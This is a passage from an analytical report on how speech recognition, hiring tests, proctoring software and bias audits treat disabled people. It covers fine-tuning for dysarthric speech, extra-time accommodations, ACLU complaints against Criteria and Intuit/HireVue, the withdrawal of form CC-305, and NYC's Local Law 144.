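| Stroke | Not tested | 20.6% → 8.6% |

Both teams cut errors roughly in half overall, but their results differ on whether fine-tuning made the system fairer. In Moure and colleagues' test, the error rate for people with cerebral palsy was 4.6 times that for people with Parkinson's disease before fine-tuning and 4.9 times afterwards. Error rates fell for both groups, but the relative gap stayed about the same. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.8.

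One possible reason is the balance of the training data. Two-thirds of Moure and colleagues' recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, but the project had recruited much more widely by its second competition. *CANDOR* (2026), a paper on a multilingual speech collection, reports that the project's speakers included 420 people with Parkinson's disease, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who had had a stroke. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two teams used different models and measures, and Nguyen and colleagues' comparison by condition included only nine people with cerebral palsy and four who had had a stroke.

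In a larger analysis of 124 speakers, Nguyen and colleagues grouped people by how badly Whisper had transcribed them. On sentences that were not in the training data, fine-tuning removed 20% of the character errors for the easiest group to recognise and 41% for the hardest, but the hardest group's error rate was still 31%, down from 52%. For new speakers, the fine-tuned model got 2.6% of characters wrong in sentences from the training data and 6.4% in new ones. Published figures from tests that reuse training sentences can therefore make a recogniser look much better than it would be in conversation.

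### Models for one condition

Trewin suspected that more diverse data could make some models worse overall, and suggested specialised models for known groups, such as deaf speakers. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) offers some support. A version of Whisper trained only on stuttered speech did better than one trained on both stuttered and fluent speech, even when tested on fluent speech. But the stuttering was artificial, so the result may not carry over to real speakers.

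A specialised model is most useful if people with the same condition sound alike. In the 2025 competition, people with Parkinson's disease supplied nearly three-quarters of the training speech, yet people with ALS benefited more. The winning system reduced the average speaker's error rate from 18.5% to 9.6% for Parkinson's disease and from 16.3% to 5.1% for ALS. Zheng and colleagues think this may be because the speakers with ALS varied less. Under the winning system, the standard deviation of speakers' error rates was 14 percentage points for Parkinson's disease and about 3 for ALS. Training on hundreds of hours of speech from people with the same diagnosis may therefore barely improve recognition for someone who has an unusual form of it.

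The software would also have to select the right model for each speaker. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) reports that a classifier meant to identify a speaker's condition from speech patterns was right 40% of the time and almost never recognised Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or stroke. The user would probably have to choose the model, and so disclose a diagnosis to whoever runs the service.

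Disclosure alone does not help an ordinary model either. When Moure and colleagues told Voxtral-Small the speaker's diagnosis and what to listen for, its word error rate rose slightly, from 13.9% to 14.9%. A full clinical description raised it to 18.9%. A description of someone with a different condition raised it to 19.0%, so the increase came from the added text itself rather than from its information about the speaker.

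### Models tuned to one speaker

The third remedy is to fit the model to one person, regardless of diagnosis. Paulo Condado, a researcher in Portugal with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, did this for himself. Strangers usually struggle to understand him, but his family and close colleagues have learned to, so he reasoned that a machine could learn his speech patterns too. Condado and Lobo (2026) explain the procedure in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*.

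Condado wrote 765 passages in Portuguese and read them aloud into a webcam microphone, producing 3 hours and 22 minutes of speech. He used 85% of the recordings to tune Whisper and the rest to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. He kept Whisper's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones on a desktop computer. This method needs less computing power and reduces the risk of overfitting. His colleague Fernando Lobo then wrote 100 new sentences, which Condado recorded on a different day.

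On these sentences, tuning reduced the word error rate from 30.4% to 12.4% (about one word in eight). For a smaller version of Whisper, the rate fell from 49.2% to 17.0%. Condado now uses the larger model with a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice, on average less than two seconds after he finishes speaking. The recordings stay on his own equipment, which matters because a voice can reveal a health condition.

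Training on three hours of Condado's own speech removed 59% of the errors. In Moure and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on hundreds of other people's voices removed 48% for the speakers with cerebral palsy. The languages and models differ, and Condado is only one person, but a few hours of speech from the person using the system seem to help a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues found that even for people already in the training data, the error rate was 5.0% on new sentences, compared with 0.75% on sentences they had recorded before. Someone who mainly needs a fixed set of commands might therefore manage with fewer recordings than someone who wants to hold a conversation.

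In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that personalised methods often require extra work from disabled people, who have to collect the data and tune the model. Condado can program and was able to read aloud for hours, but many people with severe dysarthria can do neither.

A tuned model also depends on the speaker's voice staying the same. Alsayegh and Masood describe speech in cerebral palsy as relatively stable, which suits a model like Condado's. But between 80% and 90% of people with ALS eventually develop severe dysarthria, according to *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice with the large speech model Parler* (2025). Someone who tuned a model soon after an ALS diagnosis would have to keep making new recordings as speaking became more tiring.

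Speech can also change within a day, for instance with fatigue or, in Parkinson's disease, as medication wears off. Condado and Lobo used a separate day for their test partly for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues had to test familiar speakers on recordings from the same sessions as the training recordings, which may exaggerate the benefit of training on a speaker's own voice. A cautious user would record at several times of day, including times when their speech is worse. Neither study followed anyone for months, so it is unknown how quickly a tuned model goes out of date.

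### Who is still left out

Deafness and stuttering are not among the conditions the Speech Accessibility Project recruits for, and the project records only English. Coverage in other languages is patchy. *CANDOR* combines speech from many collections, but 57 of its 90 pairings of language and condition have no speakers.

Severe impairments are also scarce in the data. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that speech therapists gave the best possible intelligibility score to most of the recordings they rated from the 2025 competition. A project that asks volunteers to record themselves at home will tend to miss people who find speaking exhausting.

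Stroke can damage language as well as pronunciation. A person with aphasia may search for a word or say the wrong one, and better recognition of sounds will not fix that. In *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025), the best fine-tuned model still got 26% of words wrong when stroke patients named pictures. Koenecke and colleagues, cited by Condado and Lobo, found that Whisper sometimes invents whole phrases, and does so more often for speakers with aphasia. An invented phrase can do more harm than a missing one, because a reader may not notice the error.

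### A wheelchair moving backwards

More training generally improved speech recognition, but it worsened an error in a well-known example involving automated vehicles. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, describes the example in her 2018 essay *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*. She tested several models for guiding vehicles through simulated street crossings with a friend who travels backwards, like the wheelchair user discussed at the workshop of disability advocates and researchers. The models directed the vehicles into the friend. After training on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they did the same with greater confidence. Most wheelchair users travel forwards, so the additional examples had probably strengthened the models' prediction that the friend would move the other way.

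This anecdote about one person cannot show how often such systems endanger wheelchair users. To measure that, a tester would send people through the same crossings on foot, in wheelchairs moving forwards, and in wheelchairs moving backwards, and count how often the system missed each person or misjudged their direction.

The speech results make the anecdote plausible but do not show that it is typical. Additional training helped most with the speakers whose speech was hardest to recognise, so more data does not generally harm unusual cases. But those models were trained on speech from many people with severe speech impairments, while the wheelchairs added to the crossing models' training data probably included none that moved like the friend's.

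## Hiring tests taken with assistive technology

In Treviranus's example, the models wrongly predicted a friend's movement because the friend had their own way of getting about. Disabled people may also take hiring tests in their own way, such as by listening to the questions instead of reading them or dictating their answers instead of typing. Their scores then depend partly on how well that method works with the test.

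### Thinking time and access time

Suppose an online test has 60 items and a limit of 30 minutes. A candidate's time per item has two parts:

time per item = t + a,

where t is thinking time and a is access time, the extra time the candidate needs to take in the question and enter the answer with assistive technology. Candidates with an ordinary screen and mouse need a moment for this too, but the test's designers have already allowed for it, so a is zero for them.

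Access time depends partly on the tool, the candidate's experience with it, and the design of the test. Someone who controls a computer with a single switch has to wait while the software highlights each possible answer in turn, which is usually slower than using a magnifier. Experienced screen-reader users often listen at speeds a beginner could not follow. If a table has no proper headings in its code, a screen reader may read out a string of numbers that the candidate has to sort out from memory.

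A candidate who needs t seconds of thinking time and a seconds of access time per item finishes L / (t + a) items in L seconds. Suppose three candidates each think for 30 seconds per item and have 1,800 seconds to work. One uses a mouse, with access time counted as zero, and finishes all 60 items. Another has an access time of 5 seconds and finishes 51, and the third has an access time of 20 seconds and finishes 36. The third candidate appears 40% slower than the first, although they think equally fast.

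An employer cannot tell from the score how much time a candidate spent thinking and how much operating the assistive technology. A candidate who finishes 51 items may spend 30 seconds thinking about each and 5 operating the technology, or 35 and 0, or 15 and 20. The third candidate thinks twice as fast as the candidate who finished all 60 items with a mouse, but ranks lower.

Giving the test twice would not expose the error either. Test companies often report how closely people's scores agree when they take a test twice. *Emotify* (2020), a brief from the US test company Criteria Corporation about its emotional intelligence test, reports a correlation of 0.77 among 322 people who took the test about two weeks apart. This kind of correlation measures random error, such as that caused by a bad night's sleep. Access time slows the same person on both occasions, so a screen reader user could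 get very consistent scores that are far too low.

Racial groups who take the same written test do not differ in access time or anything similar. A black applicant and a white applicant with the same screen and mouse operate the test in the same way. Their groups' scores may still differ because of unequal schooling or questions that assume a particular background, but an analyst can assume that everyone performed the same task.

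Language is a partial exception, because fluency often varies with ethnicity or national origin. TestGorilla, another test company, gives 20% more time to candidates who are not fluent in the test's language, but native speakers of any race do not need the extra time. Spoken tests are a more serious exception, because speech recognisers make more errors with black speakers even when everyone uses the same microphone.

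### One correction for everyone

Employers commonly meet their legal duty to accommodate disabled applicants by giving them extra time. To let a candidate keep pace with others who think equally fast, the employer would have to multiply the time limit by 1 + a/t, which is 1.17 for the candidate with 5 seconds' access time and 1.67 for the one with 20.

Employers and test companies tend to use one figure for everybody. AGCAS (2021), an association of British careers advisers, says employers' standard suggestion is 25% extra time. TestGorilla gives 50% to candidates with conditions that affect memory or concentration, such as ADHD, dyslexia or autism. Criteria's *Making Time Adjustments to Accommodate Accessibility Needs* gives employers only two options, the standard limit or 1.5 times it. The table applies these corrections to the 60-item test and adds a switch user with 40 seconds' access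 time.

| Access time per item | Items finished in 30 minutes | With 25% extra | With 50% extra | Extra time needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | None |
| 5 seconds | 51 | 60 | 60 | 5 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 36 | 45 | 54 | 20 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 25 | 32 | 38 | 40 minutes |

With time and a half, the candidate whose access time is 20 seconds is still six items short when time runs out. The candidate whose access time is 5 seconds finishes with ten minutes left to check answers, which the candidate using a mouse does not get. The same allowance gives one too little time and the other too much, although both may use a screen reader and give the same answer to a question about disability.

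A better correction would add time for each item instead of multiplying the total. An employer could estimate access time with a few practice questions that need almost no thought, then add that time to each item. The practice questions would have to match the real ones in format, because a diagram takes longer to get through with a screen reader than a sentence does. If speed is irrelevant to the job, dropping the time limit is simpler. Access time then has no effect on the score unless the system still counts it, as in Trewin's hiring example.

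Criteria adds an "Extended" tag to the score reports of candidates who receive extra time, so employers can infer that these candidates probably have a disability. TestGorilla keeps that information from employers. Criteria's *Guide to Accommodating Accessibility Requirements* warns employers against comparing extended-time scores numerically with other candidates' scores and suggests judging them against the requirements of the job. The advice is sound, but an employer that ranks hundreds of applicants by score may find it hard to follow. Employers using Criteria can also extend the time limit for everyone who applies for a particular job, so that nobody has to ask.

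Many disabled candidates need adjustments other than extra time. *Psychometric tests* (2024), a guide for disabled applicants from the University of Cambridge Careers Service, warns that employers tend to know about extra time but are probably less familiar with other adjustments.

### A test of reading faces

The time a candidate spends using assistive technology is, at least in principle, separate from the ability an employer wants to measure. Some tests create a different problem because a disability affects the measured ability itself.

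Criteria's help page for employers, *Emotify*, describes a test of the same name that takes about 20 minutes and has three parts. In the first, candidates see a face and a word for an emotion and decide whether they match, in 30 rounds of three seconds each. In the second, they read about everyday situations and predict how people will feel. In the third, they choose the most effective way to manage an emotion. Employers receive an overall percentile and a separate score for each part.

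On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria. The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and so may screen out qualified autistic applicants. The main similarity is that both involve interpreting faces and matching them to emotions. Psychologists have long used similar tasks to study autism, because many autistic people find them difficult, though some do well.

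The ACLU's main legal argument is that if Emotify resembles a diagnostic test and is likely to reveal a disability, it is probably a disability-related inquiry or medical examination, whatever Criteria calls it. US and California law bar employers from making such inquiries or requiring such examinations before a conditional job offer. An investigator can assess this argument by examining the questions, whereas group fairness measures require knowing which applicants were autistic and how many of them failed.

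Criteria could reply that Emotify measures a skill and doesn't diagnose anything, and the law lets employers ask whether an applicant can perform the tasks of the job. The investigators would then have to decide whether Emotify overlaps enough with clinical tests to count as a medical examination. The ACLU's announcement includes no response from Criteria, and no agency or court has upheld the allegations. The ACLU had already brought similar charges against another test company, Aon, on behalf of an autistic applicant who had to take its personality and cognitive tests (ACLU, *In re Aon Consulting*, 2024).

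Criteria's own guidance partly supports the concern. In its example, an autistic candidate explains that they have difficulty perceiving other people's emotional cues. According to the guide, testing this candidate's emotional intelligence "would not be appropriate", and the employer should skip the test and move the candidate to the next stage. Skipping the test is a better remedy than extra time, which would raise the limit for each face to 4.5 seconds if it applied to every round.

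But the candidate has to ask for an adjustment first, and Criteria recommends that employers request supporting documents, for example from a doctor. A candidate who does not want to tell the employer can talk to Criteria's psychologists instead. Someone who does neither, or who has never received a diagnosis, takes the standard test. Game-based tests do not reveal what they are measuring, which Criteria's 2020 brief describes as a strength, but this makes it harder for candidates to know that they need an adjustment. Tutorials before each test reduce this problem because candidates can see the format and leave to contact the recruiter.

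### A Deaf applicant's video interview

On 19 March 2025, the ACLU filed another complaint for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. The complaint was against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied Intuit's video interview platform. The following account comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), and both companies reject the allegations.

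D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons, at first answering customers' questions. Customers rated her highly, but she scored poorly on one measure, a software check of how closely staff followed a script. The software failed to recognise some of her words and recorded them as departures from the script. Intuit moved her from telephone calls to written chat. It later promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 people, and it paid her a bonus every year.

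In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion again. Intuit invited her to a recorded video interview in which the platform presented about a dozen questions. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her to turn on the platform's subtitles, but she found no such option and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which contained mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August. The feedback she received the next month included advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". She called that comment "deeply offensive" in an account published by the ACLU of Florida.

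The ACLU describes two ways the interview may have misjudged her. The captions may have given her the wrong question, and her answer would then have seemed unfocused to any listener. Extra time would have helped little, because rereading a faulty caption may not recover the missing word. Software may also have transcribed her answers badly and then scored the transcript. The complaint cites a study by Robin Zhao and colleagues (2024) in which speech recognisers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

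The companies' replies mainly address the second of these. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue assessment based on AI. Intuit also called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

D.K.'s evidence that software scored her is indirect. She inferred it from the generic wording of the feedback and the address it came from. If Friedman is right, people must have judged her answers, and the claim about faulty transcription fails for this interview. The claim about captions would still stand, because it does not depend on how the answers were scored. Intuit's records could settle both claims by showing who or what assessed her and how the company handled her request.

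The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither agency appears to have announced a decision.

HireVue acknowledges in its general guidance that such decisions are hard to automate. Because impairments range from mild to severe, it recommends that a person decide what each candidate needs. Its platform lets candidates request extra time, but D.K. asked for accurate captions.

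### Remote exam monitoring

Some employers also monitor candidates who take a test at home. The software typically uses the webcam and microphone to estimate where a candidate is looking, whether their face stays in view and whether anyone else is speaking. It flags anything unusual as possible cheating, and a reviewer may examine the recording.

Proctoring software may flag many adaptations as unusual. A blind candidate may never look at the screen. Someone with low vision may lean so close that part of their face is out of the camera's view, and a screen reader may sound like another person in the room. Involuntary eye movements or tics can also trigger flags, even when the candidate uses no assistive technology.

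The ACLU's complaint against Criteria also covers the company's AI monitoring tools, but the announcement does not give the rate at which they flag disabled candidates. Published figures are scarce, so the size of the problem is uncertain. Errors affecting disabled candidates could be hard to see in an overall error rate, as with other small groups. If 1% of candidates have involuntary eye movements and the software wrongly flags 80% of them, these candidates add less than one percentage point to the overall rate of false flags.

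A reviewer who knew about the eye movements could dismiss the flags, but only if the candidate had disclosed the condition. Candidates have more freedom when they are not monitored. Under the US Office of Personnel Management's *Reasonable Accommodation for USA Hire Assessments*, applicants who take hiring tests at home without supervision can use a screen reader, or a person who reads aloud, without asking permission. This policy weakens protection against cheating somewhat, because the employer cannot tell whether the person reading aloud is also supplying answers. An employer could limit that risk by repeating part of the test under supervision for the few people it intends to hire.

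### When speed or reading emotion is part of the job

Employers can defend some of these tests by pointing to the demands of the job. An emergency call handler has to act quickly, and a nurse may need to notice that a patient is frightened. The ADA allows an employer to use a test that screens out disabled people if the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, draws a similar standard from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

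OPM's *Emotional Intelligence Tests* reports that tests that ask people to solve emotional problems, instead of rating themselves, help to predict job performance, especially in work that depends on good relationships. Criteria recommends Emotify particularly for management, sales and customer service roles. But it also describes the test as appropriate for any role, which is much harder to defend, since even a customer service agent may work by telephone and never see a customer's face.

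Criteria's own evidence is also weak. Its 2020 brief reports "strong correlations" with workplace outcomes, but among 931 people the correlation between Emotify scores and self-reported conflict at work was −0.19. Squaring that correlation shows that the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict. For self-reported stress, the correlation was −0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation. Small correlations can still be useful to an employer that hires thousands of people, and people who scored below average were twice as likely to report conflict. However, neither outcome measures job performance, and the brief gives no separate workplace results for the three-second face-matching task, which most resembles the clinical tests.

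Even a strong correlation in the general population might not hold for autistic people, who may manage relationships in other ways. An autistic manager might ask colleagues how they feel instead of relying on their expressions. The job may allow plenty of time for this even though a test with a three-second limit doesn't.

If a job requires quick work, an employer has a reason to care about access time as well as thinking time, since both affect how much the employee gets done. But access time in the test may be very different from access time at work, where people know the software and have set up their own equipment. Suppose a candidate needs 30 seconds of thinking time per item, plus 20 seconds of access time in an unfamiliar test or 5 seconds in the job. The candidate would complete 36 items in half an hour on the test, but 51 at work.

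Intuit used this defence in its invitation to D.K., explaining that it timed the questions because the role would also require finding correct answers under time pressure. That may well be true of a tax support manager. But by her account, Intuit had already measured how quickly she answered her team's questions over three tax seasons, and she had always scored very well. Those records showed how fast she worked when she could read the questions, so they are better evidence of her speed than a timed interview with unreliable captions.

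## The US disability self-identification form and New York's audit law

Many ways of checking a hiring system for bias depend on knowing which applicants are disabled. US law largely forbids employers to ask applicants about this, but from March 2014 to September 2026 many companies with federal contracts had to give applicants and staff a government form, CC-305, that asked whether they had a disability. The answers were the closest thing many American employers had to the disability labels that group fairness measures require.

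### Form CC-305 and the 7% goal

Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires federal contractors to take "affirmative action" for disabled people, which means making active efforts to hire and promote them as well as not discriminating. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Department of Labor, enforces this requirement. Contractors used to ask about disability only after offering someone a job, according to OFCCP's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026). A 2013 rule made them ask applicants before an offer as well, and ask existing staff every five years. The latest version of the self-identification form allowed three answers: "yes" (now or in the past), "no" and "I do not want to answer". Contractors had to keep the answers confidential and not use them in hiring decisions.

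The 2013 rule also set a goal for disabled people to make up 7% of the workers in each group of similar jobs, or of the whole workforce in companies with 100 or fewer employees. The goal applied to contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more. Missing the goal was not a violation, but a contractor that missed it had to look for barriers and try to remove them. From fiscal year 2020 onwards, OFCCP cited contractors for more than 75 violations for skipping the analysis or the follow-up.

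The Department of Labor had derived the 7% mainly from the American Community Survey, whose six questions miss many people whom the law counts as disabled. The form used a broader legal definition and gave conditions such as diabetes and depression as examples. If everyone had answered candidly, many contractors would probably have exceeded 7% without hiring anyone.

Few seem to have done so. Disability:IN (2025), a non-profit that advises companies on disability, collects figures from large employers. In the median company, the share of new hires who said they were disabled rose from 2.15% in 2019 to 5.0% in 2024. The rise is hard to interpret because the number of US companies in the survey tripled over the same period, and each could choose whether to report this figure. The companies may also have hired more disabled people, or persuaded more of those they hired to say so.

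### Employer records and anonymous surveys

In 2023 the consultancy BCG published an anonymous survey of nearly 28,000 employees in 16 countries. About 25% said they had a disability or a medical condition that limited a major life activity. Most companies record a figure of 4% to 7%. Taken at face value, this means employers know about only 16% to 28% of their disabled staff.

A Canadian survey gives a very different impression. In it, 57% of disabled respondents had told prospective employers about their disability.

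The figures probably differ mainly because the surveys count different people. BCG's question covers an employee with severe migraines who has never thought of herself as disabled. She would be less likely to be counted as disabled in a survey about disability, and she might sincerely answer "no" on her employer's form. The surveys also count different kinds of disclosure. A candidate who asks an interviewer for captions has told a prospective employer, but may never tick a box that reaches the company's records. Someone who told one employer and hid the disability from five others may still count as having disclosed it. Company records miss people who became disabled after they last filled in a form, and usually treat a blank answer as a "no".

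All three figures could be true of the same company. Suppose 250 of its 1,000 employees would answer "yes" to BCG's question, but only 80 of them consider themselves disabled. If 57% of those 80 told the company, its records would show 46 disabled employees, or 4.6%.

The people who disclose are also unlikely to be typical of disabled employees. One disabled commenter told OFCCP that the form's data were unreliable because many employees with non-obvious disabilities, himself included, often did not disclose them. Some feared stigma, and others doubted that answering would change anything. Another commenter, who had worked with the regulations professionally, said that people with visible disabilities often felt they had no real choice about disclosing. A company's records may therefore include many of its wheelchair users but few of its employees with depression.

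### What disclosure costs

In *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Mason Ameri, Lisa Schur and colleagues tested whether the fear of disclosure is justified. They applied for 6,016 advertised accounting jobs on behalf of invented, well-qualified candidates. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third mentioned Asperger's syndrome (a form of autism), and a third mentioned no disability. The researchers chose these two conditions because neither was likely to reduce an accountant's productivity. They assigned the letters at random, so a consistent difference in employers' responses would be due to the disclosure.

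Candidates who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer positive responses, with little difference between the two conditions. At that rate, a disabled accountant would have to send about 35% more applications to get the same number of positive responses. The gap was concentrated among the more experienced candidates, so better qualifications did not reduce it.

The gap was also concentrated among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. The 7% goal applied only to contractors with at least 50 employees, so the penalty for disclosing to them may have been smaller. Ameri and colleagues' candidates disclosed in a letter to the person choosing whom to interview. Contractors had to keep CC-305 away from that person, but applicants had to trust them to do so. The experiment covers one occupation and measures only employers' first response, but it gives disabled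 applicants a good reason to be cautious.

### How selective disclosure distorts the impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs with employers that use the same screening software. Of these applicants, 200 are disabled, but only 20 say so.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Disabled and disclosed | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Disabled and undisclosed | 180 | 18 | 10% |

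The employers hire 22 of the 200 disabled applicants, or 11%. The true impact ratio is 11% divided by 20%, or 0.55, well below the 0.8 threshold under which a ratio usually counts as a warning sign.

An auditor cannot calculate this, because the records show only 20 disabled applicants and 980 others. The employers hired 4 of the 20 (20%) and 178 of the 980 (18.2%). The auditor's ratio is 20 divided by 18.2, or 1.10, so the software seems to favour disabled people slightly.

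Two errors raise the ratio from 0.55 to 1.10. The auditor's comparison group includes the 180 disabled applicants who did not disclose, which lowers that group's hiring rate. This is the smaller error. If the 20 who disclosed had been hired at 11%, the rate for all disabled applicants, it would have raised the ratio only to 0.60. The rest of the increase arises because the applicants who disclosed were hired at a higher rate than those who did not.

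For example, disabled applicants who disclose could ask for a screen-reader version of the test or accurate captions, while those who don't disclose might take the standard test and score badly. The audit would then measure how the software treats disabled people who have an accommodation, and would count those without one as non-disabled.

Collecting more applications would not help. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the ratio would still be 1.10, and the auditor would be more confident in it.

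An anonymous survey showing that 200 applicants were disabled would not let the auditor correct the figure either. The auditor would also need to know how many of the 180 who did not disclose a disability were among the 178 other hires. The true ratio would be 0.09 if none were and 0.99 if 32 were, and the employers' records are consistent with both.

Selective disclosure can also make a system look worse than it is for disabled people as a whole. Suppose all applicants have a 20% chance of being hired, but disclosing a disability reduces that chance by 26%. Ameri and colleagues measured employers' first responses, so applying their figure to hiring is only an illustration. The 20 who disclose then have a 14.8% chance, and the auditor can expect a ratio of 0.74, while the expected ratio for all 200 disabled applicants is 0.97. The 20 face discrimination that the other 180 avoided by not disclosing.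 An auditor who does not know why people disclosed cannot tell whether the ratio is too high or too low.

### The end of the form

On 21 August 2026, OFCCP published a rule that withdrew the 7% goal and the requirements to ask about disability and keep related records. The Department of Labor's *Voluntary Self-Identification of Disability Form* gives 21 September as the date it was discontinued. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, points out that contractors above the size threshold must still keep affirmative action plans for disabled people. But they no longer have to count disabled applicants or hires to judge whether the plans work.

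OFCCP relies mainly on the ADA, which forbids employers to "make inquiries of a job applicant" about whether the applicant is disabled. Before making an offer, an employer may ask only whether someone can do the job, or what it needs to know to respond to a request for an accommodation. After an offer, it may ask about disability if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone has started work, any such question must be job-related and necessary to the business.

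The 2013 rule described CC-305 as an "invitation to self-identify". OFCCP now argues that this wording makes no difference, because the ADA restricts what employers may ask even when answering is voluntary. Congress made an exception for voluntary medical examinations in staff health programmes but none for affirmative action, and OFCCP infers that Congress did not intend one. The agency also feared that the 7% goal would push contractors into using quotas. It expects the change to save about $80 million a year, or roughly $670 for each of the 120,000 workplaces covered.

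Objectors had several legal replies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, had long said in guidance that the ban does not restrict invitations required under Section 503. Congressional committee reports suggested the same. The Institute for Workplace Equality (2025), an association of large federal contractors, noted that a federal appeals court had upheld the 2013 rule. Other commenters cited a provision that the ADA must not be read to set a lower standard than the Rehabilitation Act or its regulations.

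OFCCP answered that neither the guidance nor the committee reports can override the law's text. The appeals court had deferred to the agency's interpretation under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, and had not examined how the ADA's ban affects Section 503. As for the lower standard, OFCCP considers not being asked about disability a protection in itself.

The government has the stronger argument about the wording, since it is hard to see how a form that asks about disability is not an inquiry. But the ban helps to stop employers from using a disability against an applicant, and a confidential form that hiring managers never see poses much less of that danger, so the objectors have the stronger argument about purpose. The legal question will probably remain open until a court compares the two statutes directly.

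The Institute for Workplace Equality argued that without disability data contractors cannot tell whether they are discriminating, including by proxy. OFCCP replied that contractors can review job requirements, advertise through disability organisations and make sure that online tests work with screen readers, all without knowing who is disabled. These steps are useful, and the last could have protected the assistive-technology users in Trewin's hiring example. But a company could take all of them and still use a model that rejects people with gaps in employment. The company would need to know which applicants were disabled to find out how many of them the model had rejected.

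DCI Consulting's *Public Comments Oppose OFCCP's Proposed Changes to Disability Regs* describes "overwhelming opposition" in the comments on the proposal. Davidson (2026), writing for the American Association of People with Disabilities in *On Labor Day, AAPD Strongly Condemns Department of Labor Actions Reversing Disability*, predicts that future data will be less complete and less accurate. The loss to national statistics may be small, because the forms went to employers and the Department never compiled them for research. The larger loss is that each contractor will know less about its own hiring.

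Enforcement had weakened before the rule. *Disability Employment*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department had suspended its audits of contractors after January 2025. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2025, 532 audits found violations of Section 503. GAO recommended that the Department resume its oversight.

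In its explanation of the rule, OFCCP says that contractors may keep asking applicants and employees whether they are disabled if they believe they have a lawful basis. But the amended regulation makes it unlawful to ask, with limited exceptions. Few company lawyers are likely to recommend taking that risk to get better statistics.

### New York City's Local Law 144

By contrast, New York City requires employers to publish the figures for race and sex. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the software.

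The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of applicant by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. For example, if a tool scores 400 women and 600 men, and 180 of the women and 320 of the men are above the median, the rates are 45% and 53.3%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.84. This measure can miss disparities at the top of the ranking. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all 20 could be men and the ratio would still be 0.84.

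The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's size and selection rate. This rule prevents alarming ratios based on only a few people. The summary must also state how many applicants the auditor could not place in a category. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it permits the use of a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although the result might help an applicant sue under other laws.

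Published audits are rare. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their software is covered. An employer that receives a poor result also has an incentive to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law does not apply, before publishing. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample, much like the applicants who disclose a disability, and good ratios among them are weak evidence about the tools in general use.

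The city has done little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

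### Adding disability to the audit

If New York added disability to the list of categories and applied its existing formula to the example of 1,000 applicants, the 20 who disclosed a disability would become the comparison group, with a ratio of 1, because they had the highest selection rate. Everyone else would have a ratio of 0.91. A reader of the published summary would conclude that the tool slightly disadvantaged people without disabilities.

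The 20 make up exactly 2% of applicants, so if one of them had not disclosed a disability, the auditor could have left out their ratio. Lowering the 2% threshold would bring more small groups into the audit but would not make their ratios more reliable. Dividing disabled applicants by sex and race, as the law does for its existing categories, would leave most groups with one or two people.

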